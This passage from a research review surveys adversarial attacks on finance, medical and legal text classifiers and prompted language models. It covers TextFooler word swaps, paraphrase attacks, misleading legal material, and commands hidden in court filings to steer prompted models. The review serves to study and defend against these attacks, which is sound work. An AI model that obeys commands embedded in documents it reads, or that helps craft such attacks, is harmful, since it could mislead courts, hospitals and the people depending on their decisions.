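If a sentence lies 2 units from the boundary and rewording can move it 5 units closer per unit of change in meaning, *Z* is 2/5, or 0.4. The theory predicts that a paraphrase can flip the label only if it changes the meaning by more than 0.4, so sentences with a low *Z* are more vulnerable.

In one version of the test, rewording could typically move FinBERT's vector about five times as far in the most sensitive direction as towards the boundary. In the other, the ratio was about eleven. Most of FinBERT's sensitivity to wording therefore has no effect on the label.

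Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested the score, *Z*, on 185 sentences from Financial PhraseBank that FinBERT had labelled correctly. Each sentence had up to 40 paraphrases, generated by Turetken and Leippold's method. Given one sentence whose label had been flipped by a paraphrase of limited size and one whose label had not, *Z* ranked the first as more vulnerable 91% of the time. It was less accurate at predicting how large a change was needed to flip a label, with a rank correlation of 0.58, where 1 would be a perfect ordering.

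The score isn't reliable as an exact limit. At the largest change in meaning tested, it predicted that about 97% of sentences could be flipped, but the search flipped at most 39%. Part of the gap arises because the formula assumes FinBERT's vector keeps moving at the same rate, but the movement levels off as changes get larger. The paraphrases also covered few of the directions that matter. The search flipped 11% of sentences with four paraphrases each and 31% with 25, so a failed attack is weak evidence that a sentence is safe. The correlation is also a little puzzling, because it is supposed to cover only sentences that flipped, yet it includes 184 of them.

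### Near-perfect accuracy on medical text

An experiment with patients' descriptions of lung problems shows that a classifier's accuracy on unaltered text reveals little about its fragility. In *Exploiting vulnerabilities of machine learning models in medical text*, Maulana, Basuki and Wardhana (2025) trained three kinds of classifier to sort these descriptions into eight groups: MedBERT, a medical version of BERT; a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees; and a stack, in which a final model combines the predictions of three simpler ones. All three reached 99.97% or 99.98% accuracy on unaltered text.

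They then attacked each classifier on 1,000 texts, using TextFooler and a version of it that takes its substitute words from BERT. The table gives the attack success rates from their results.

| Classifier | TextFooler | TextFooler with BERT's substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| MedBERT | 85% | 36% |
| Random forest | 28% | 18% |
| Stack of simpler models | 5% | 4% |

The abstract gives slightly different figures for TextFooler, 76.8% for "BERT" and 5.21% for the stack. The higher figure for MedBERT matches the reported drop in accuracy from 99.97% to 14.60%.

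Maulana and colleagues call the near-perfect accuracy unrealistic and suggest that overfitting or leakage between the training and test data may explain it. Leakage looks likely because the texts contain random rare words, as in "a lung that is anticeremonial healthy", and the four misclassified examples are all versions of one repeated sentence, "I can't breathe", with different rare words added. If the dataset contains many such near-copies, a random split would put some in the training data and others in the test data. The classifiers could then score almost perfectly by recognising familiar sentences.

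The attack also sometimes changed which label was correct. In one text it replaced "mucus" with "pus", among other swaps, and the predicted label changed from an obstructive lung disease to an infectious one. Pus is a common sign of infection, so the new label may be reasonable.

The stack might resist attacks because it spreads its decision over many words. Simple classifiers often average the vectors of all the words in a text, so replacing one word has little effect. This would fit the argument that several cues protect a classifier better than one, but Maulana and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They also didn't compare MedBERT with a general BERT, so the result doesn't show that medical training made MedBERT fragile.

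### When the cue is the name of the answer

In *Towards Adversarial Attacks for Clinical Document Classification*, Fatehi, Alasad and Alawad (2022) attacked a convolutional network that sorts cancer pathology reports by type of cancer. The network was biased towards the most common types and towards certain keywords, mostly the names of the cancers.

An organ's name is a sensible cue to the type of cancer, but it can mislead. A report on a lung tumour might mention that the patient once had breast cancer, and a network that gives too much weight to "breast" could then choose the wrong type. An attacker could exploit this by adding a true but irrelevant detail from the patient's history.

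To reduce the problem, Fatehi and colleagues used training to filter out features that the network was biased towards but could lose without becoming less accurate overall. This is possible only when the reports contain other evidence for the same answer, which is the kind of repetition that may make formulaic text safer.

### Is the fixed phrasing to blame?

None of these studies varies how predictable the language is while keeping the model the same. The lung experiment instead used the same texts for three classifiers, and the attack success rate ranged from 5% to 85%, so the type of model can matter a great deal.

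The closest thing to a test is to compare one model's results on formal news and on tweets, which are usually less formulaic. In Liu and colleagues' study, ChameleonAttack succeeded against FinBERT about 93% of the time on both. TextFooler's success rate was one to two percentage points lower on the formal sentences for all four models. If formulaic language made classifiers fragile, one would expect the opposite, though the difference is small and the texts differ in other ways too.

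Turetken and Leippold's attack produced a larger difference in the same direction. According to the review, it changed FinBERT's label for 30% of sentences from Financial PhraseBank, compared with 54% for tweets. But FinBERT had trained on Financial PhraseBank. On another set of financial news that it had not trained on, the figure was 50%, nearly as high as for tweets. Whether FinBERT had trained on the text therefore seems to matter more than how formal the text is.

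Moradi and Samwald found large drops in score on sentences from research abstracts, which may be a sign that formulaic language makes a classifier fragile. But their tasks differed in too many ways to show that the fixed pattern of abstracts caused the drops.

A proper test would use two versions of a dataset that state the same facts, one in stock phrases and the other in varied wording. Researchers could train a copy of the same model on each version, run the same attack on both, and check the altered texts by hand. They would also need to reverse some of the facts, because a classifier that has learned only the stock phrases might resist synonym changes but still miss the difference between a profit and a loss.

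## Is a general-purpose language model a safer choice than a specialised one?

A large general model can be more accurate than a small specialised classifier, but nobody has shown that it is reliably harder to fool. When researchers fine-tuned larger models as classifiers, attacks worked about as well on them as on BERT, and sometimes better. Large instruction-following models are fairly robust to typos and everyday synonyms, but misleading text from the same field changes their answers much more often.

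### Pre-training, size and use

"General" can refer to a model's pre-training, its size or the way people use it. BERT and LEGAL-BERT are the same size but learned from different texts, so attacking both tests the effect of specialisation. BERT and Gemma 7B, a Google model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), are both general, so comparing them mainly tests the effect of size. A fine-tuned BERT and a prompted GPT-5.2 also differ in that BERT learns the task from labelled examples, while GPT-5.2 gets written instructions with the text, such as "choose the correct charge".

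A hospital that replaces a BioBERT classifier with a prompted general model changes the training data, the method of classification and usually the model's size all at once. If the new system is harder to fool, the hospital can't tell which change helped. Comparisons between general and specialised models of equal size have had mixed results so far. BERT was harder to fool than BioBERT in Mondal's medical test but slightly easier to fool than Legal-BERT in Raj and Devi's legal test. RoBERTa, another general model, was harder to fool than the specialised models in both tests.

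### Large models as fine-tuned classifiers

*Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2024) compares small and large models on BODEGA, a benchmark with four misinformation tasks. The tasks are to decide whether a news article comes from a heavily partisan source, whether a sentence uses a propaganda technique, whether evidence from Wikipedia supports a claim, and whether a Twitter thread spreads a rumour. Using about 400 texts per task, the researchers ran eight attacks against a small network trained from scratch, BERT, Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B. They trained all four models on labelled examples, but none had specialised pre-training, so the study compares models by size rather than specialisation.

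Each altered text gets a score:

BODEGA score = label changed (1 or 0) × similarity in meaning × similarity in spelling

A separate language model rates the similarity in meaning from 0 to 1. The similarity in spelling is 1 minus the ratio of character edits to the length of the longer text. If an altered text flips the label, its score is the product of the two similarities, so 0.80 and 0.95 give 0.76. A failed attack scores 0. An average of 0.5 could mean that tiny changes flipped half the texts or that heavier changes flipped nearly all of them, so it isn't an attack success rate.

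The table gives the highest average score that any attack reached when the attacker wanted misinformation to pass as credible. Higher scores mean the classifier was easier to fool.

| Task | Small network | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fact-checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

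Przybyła and colleagues conclude that large models are often more vulnerable than smaller ones, with attacks on Gemma up to 27% more successful than those on BERT. The 27% figure comes from fact-checking alone, where attacks scored 0.52 against Gemma 7B and 0.41 against BERT. The gaps on propaganda and rumours are smaller. On partisan news, Gemma 7B was much harder to fool than BERT, and the best attack on it took 2,313 queries per article, compared with 754 for BERT.

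Gemma 7B's disadvantage also mostly disappears when the attacker accepts any change of label. It then scored lower than BERT on partisan news (0.45 against 0.60) and propaganda (0.44 against 0.50), about the same on rumours, and higher only on fact-checking. These results suggest that size doesn't reliably help, but they are weaker evidence that it hurts. The researchers also adjusted all of BERT's weights but trained the Gemma models with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights. Results from finance are similarly mixed. FinGPT, which is much larger than FinBERT, was slightly harder to fool by rewording but about as easy to fool by adding text.

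Przybyła and colleagues read 80 of the highest-scoring altered texts and judged that 82.5% still deserved their original label. One failure changed "1986 film" to "1987 film", which made a true claim about the film's date false. Only one of the 20 news articles failed this check, compared with eight of the 20 rumour threads, because an article usually repeats its message, so changing a word need not alter it. All 80 texts came from attacks on the small network, though, so the check doesn't show how many of the texts that fooled Gemma still deserved their original label.

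### Classifiers built on other classifiers

Developers often make a specialised classifier by fine-tuning one that someone else has already fine-tuned. In *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) studied this practice on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They found 45,688 text classifiers, of which the 20 most popular accounted for 86% of downloads. They attacked 20 classifiers in six ways. The mean success rate was 52.7%, and the averages for individual classifiers ranged from 30% to 78%.

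The success rate hardly varied across the four datasets. Qin and colleagues note that the datasets differ in field, style and terminology, but all four consist of English reviews, three of films and one of Amazon products, so we can't infer from them how legal or medical language affects an attack.

Using only reviews also makes the success rates hard to interpret. The classifiers include a Japanese sentiment model, a detector of harassment in Spanish tweets, and FinBERT-ESG, which sorts text by environmental, social and governance topics. A film review has no obvious correct label among those topics. Qin and colleagues count every wrong answer on an altered text as a successful attack, apparently even when the classifier was wrong before the attack. A classifier could therefore look fragile just because it wasn't made for English reviews.

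To test the effect of further fine-tuning, Qin and colleagues compared ten pairs of models, each consisting of a parent and a classifier that developers had derived from it. In the eight pairs with a BERT-type design, the attack success rate was on average 16.8 percentage points higher for the derived classifier. The abstract gives 12.6, which may be the average over all ten pairs. In the other two pairs, the derived classifier was harder to fool. Both pairs use ELECTRA, which is pre-trained to spot replaced words, and Qin and colleagues suggest that this training may help against attacks that replace words.

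The two largest increases may have occurred simply because the second model in each pair is less suited to English reviews than the first. The success rate rose by more than 35 points between FinBERT and FinBERT-ESG, and by more than 30 between an English hate-speech classifier and the Spanish harassment detector. FinBERT-ESG's listed parent is Araci's FinBERT, but its publisher's name suggests that it was derived from the unrelated FinBERT by Yang and colleagues. Qin and colleagues used ChatGPT to identify many of the parents from written descriptions, and two models with the same name are easy to confuse.

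Weaknesses seemed to carry over from the parent model to the child. Attacks on the child succeeded 78.6% of the time when they started from texts already known to fool the parent, compared with 58.2% when they started from ordinary texts. Elsewhere the paper gives 71.3% for the carry-over. If a court or hospital fine-tunes a popular public classifier, an attacker could use the public version to find promising texts before querying the real target.

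### When an extra training stage makes a model easier to fool

*On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (Turbal, Mazur and colleagues, 2025) reports a better-controlled test of extra training. The researchers fine-tuned ten general models on 600 labelled texts to detect hate speech, political bias or gender bias, then repeated this with an extra first stage of training on 12,000 texts from one of the other tasks. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over the three tasks and two attacks, TextFooler and A2T.

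| Model | Parameters | Without extra stage | With extra stage | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 46.5 | 53.0 | +6.4 |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 49.2 | 50.8 | +1.6 |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 41.5 | 49.0 | +7.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 40.6 | 44.7 | +4.1 |
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 43.9 | 48.8 | +4.9 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | 40.5 | 45.3 | +4.8 |
| GPT-2 large | 762 million | 44.2 | 44.8 | +0.6 |
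| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 49.5 | 52.1 | +2.6 |
| Gemma 2B | 2 billion | 55.9 | 56.6 | +0.6 |
| Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | 50.0 | 48.8 | −1.2 |

The extra stage made nine of the ten models easier to fool on average. It often made them slightly more accurate too, so a developer who checked only accuracy could choose the version that is easier to fool. On gender bias, for example, BERT's clean accuracy rose from 76.8% to 77.8% while the attack success rate rose from 43.6% to 55.8%.

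The extra stage generally did less harm to the larger models, which Turbal and colleagues describe as more resilient, but the larger models weren't harder to fool overall. Gemma 2B was the easiest to fool, with or without the extra stage, while RoBERTa-large and GPT-2 large were the hardest to fool after it. The three largest models were also trained with LoRA, so the effect of size is again confounded with that of the training method.

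This gives some reason to worry about specialisation, which also adds a stage of training. But the extra stage here used labelled examples from a related task, and domain pre-training does not use such examples, so the two could affect robustness differently.

The researchers also trained BERT on the three tasks in turn, with and without altered texts making up 10% of the training data as a defence. The defence lowered A2T's final success rate on gender bias from 33.1% to 26.4%, but raised it on the closely related task of hate speech from 21.6% to 25.3%.

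### Prompted models on legal questions

Tests of prompted models usually apply fixed or random edits, whereas TextFooler searches for the most damaging change. A small drop in accuracy on these tests therefore doesn't show that a model would resist a determined attacker.

*Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model from 2025, on law exam questions with random extra characters inserted, with a 30% chance of an insertion at each character. Its accuracy stayed at 74% on the English multiple-choice questions and fell by four points from 51% on the German ones. BioBERT, by contrast, could fail because of a few well-chosen typos.

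Word substitutions did more harm, especially when the model had to write out its answer. The researchers replaced about 15% of the words with BERT's suggestions, so some altered questions may have had different correct answers. They did not test a specialised legal model this way.

A general-purpose model's accuracy can also depend heavily on how its instructions are worded, a risk that fine-tuned classifiers avoid because they take no instructions. The same researchers asked the older Gemini 1.5 Flash to rate the fairness of clauses in terms of service. When they told it to judge only the legal effect and not to hesitate to give a strong rating, its accuracy in English rose from about 44% to 66%.

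*J&H* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared four general models with Farui, a legal model from Alibaba. Each model read the facts of a Chinese criminal case and chose between the correct charge and three that lawyers might confuse with it. The researchers then replaced words or added misleading legal material. Their measure is the same as the attack success rate, although they fixed the edits in advance. The table gives some of their results on 3,323 cases, in percent.

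| Change | GPT-3.5 | Baichuan2 | ChatGLM3 | Llama 3 | Farui (legal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday synonyms for legally important words | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Legal synonyms for the same words | 7 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| Legal elements of a similar crime added to the facts | 11 | 31 | 12 | 37 | 12 |
| Similar crime named in the question | 23 | 16 | 27 | 26 | 11 |
| Wrong opinion from a law student added | 23 | 17 | 22 | 40 | 20 |

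Legal synonyms did several times as much damage as everyday ones, which fits the idea that an attacker needs the field's own words. Misleading statements did even more damage. Legal experts chose the edits so that the correct charge would stay the same, but some edits are debatable. For example, a sentence describing the elements of another crime, placed at the end of the facts, could be read as a new fact.

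Hu and colleagues conclude that the legal model, Farui, is more robust than the general ones. Farui had the highest accuracy after most changes, but also before them (85%, compared with 67% to 78% for the general models). It lost the smallest share of its correct answers on only four of the 16 misleading or neutral changes. When the wrong opinion came from a judge, it lost 35% of its correct answers, a larger share than three of the four general models lost. The models also differ in size and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of legal training.

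Better prompts didn't consistently solve the problem. When the prompt included two worked examples, Baichuan2's loss caused by adding elements of a similar crime fell from 31% to 3%, but Farui's rose from 12% to 27%.

### Changes that should matter and changes that shouldn't

A model that never changes its answer would pass all of these tests, even if it ignored the facts. *Which Changes Matter?* addresses this by testing two kinds of edit to Chinese criminal cases. Some edits change the law that applies, for example by turning an intentional act into a negligent one. Others, such as adding an irrelevant expert opinion or a fabricated legal authority, should not change the answer.

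The researchers tested GPT-5.2 by itself and as part of LexGuard, a system they built to check its reasoning. In LexGuard, one copy of the model looks for facts and laws that support the prosecution, and another does the same for the defence. A logic program then checks whether the facts meet the formal conditions of each law. If the two sides conflict, the system goes back to the facts or the rules and tries again.

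| Result | GPT-5.2 alone | LexGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer when it should | 74% | 84% |
| Kept its answer when it should | 6% | 26% |
| Kept a correct answer when it should | 1% | 16% |

The 6% is less alarming than it looks because the task was strict. The model had to list the laws that apply, so adding or dropping a single law presumably counted as a change. The irrelevant edits also seem to have been deliberately misleading text, including commands to reach a particular verdict. An ordinary synonym should do much less harm. The first row also has a weakness, because it counts any new answer, even a wrong one. A separate score for choosing the correct laws rose from 0.69 to 0.77 with LexGuard.

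The paper also reports attack success rates of 56% for GPT-5.2 and 50% for LexGuard. Under the usual formula, a model that kept only 1% of its correct answers would have a rate of 99%, so these rates must measure something narrower. LexGuard's checks take about 107 seconds and cost 8 cents per case.

Accuracy on unaltered cases is a stronger reason to prefer the general model. GPT-5.2 scored 75.5 out of 100 for identifying the specific offence provisions in one set of cases, while two specialised legal models scored 69.3 and 48.8. On a second set, which required a separate answer for each defendant, GPT-5.2 scored 76.5 and the legal models scored about 1 and 2. Scores that low suggest the legal models failed to follow the required format or to separate the defendants, so the scores may understate their legal ability. The researchers didn't test either legal model on the misleading edits.

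### Medical models under noise and rewording

The medical results depend on how the researchers changed the questions. Ghosh and colleagues found medical models less consistent than large general ones when a question ruled out a risk factor. But when the researchers added plausible-looking noise to the questions, the medical models scored well, particularly in widely used languages, and small general models scored worst. The score measures how similar a model's answers are before and after the noise is added, so a model that gives the same wrong answer both times still scores well. All the models answered prompts, but they differed in size, which again complicates the comparison.

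Alkaeed compares general and medical models that differ in both pre-training and size, and BioBERT can't follow written instructions as GPT-3.5 can. A difference in how easily the two are fooled would therefore be weak evidence about whether medical training makes a model fragile.

Ming and colleagues found that replacing a disease or drug with another of the same kind harmed the performance of fine-tuned medical classifiers more than replacing it with a synonym, a pattern similar to the one in Chinese criminal law. When they replaced only 30% of the medical terms with synonyms, their specially trained classifiers performed much like the ordinary one. The benefit of the training became clearer only with heavier changes.

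### Fine-tuned or prompted?

None of these studies ran the same attack on a fine-tuned classifier and a prompted model using the same texts. Most of the models tested are also well behind those of late 2026. BERT dates from 2018, Gemma and Llama 3 date from 2024, and GPT-5.2, the newest, is a generation behind OpenAI's current models. Newer models may resist misleading text better.

Switching to a prompted model also changes which attacks are possible. A service that returns only labels would prevent attacks such as TextFooler, but a prompted model can mistake text in a document for an instruction. The litigants who hid commands in court filings were counting on this. A fine-tuned BERT does not follow instructions, though added words can still change its label, as the trigger phrases for unfair contract terms did.
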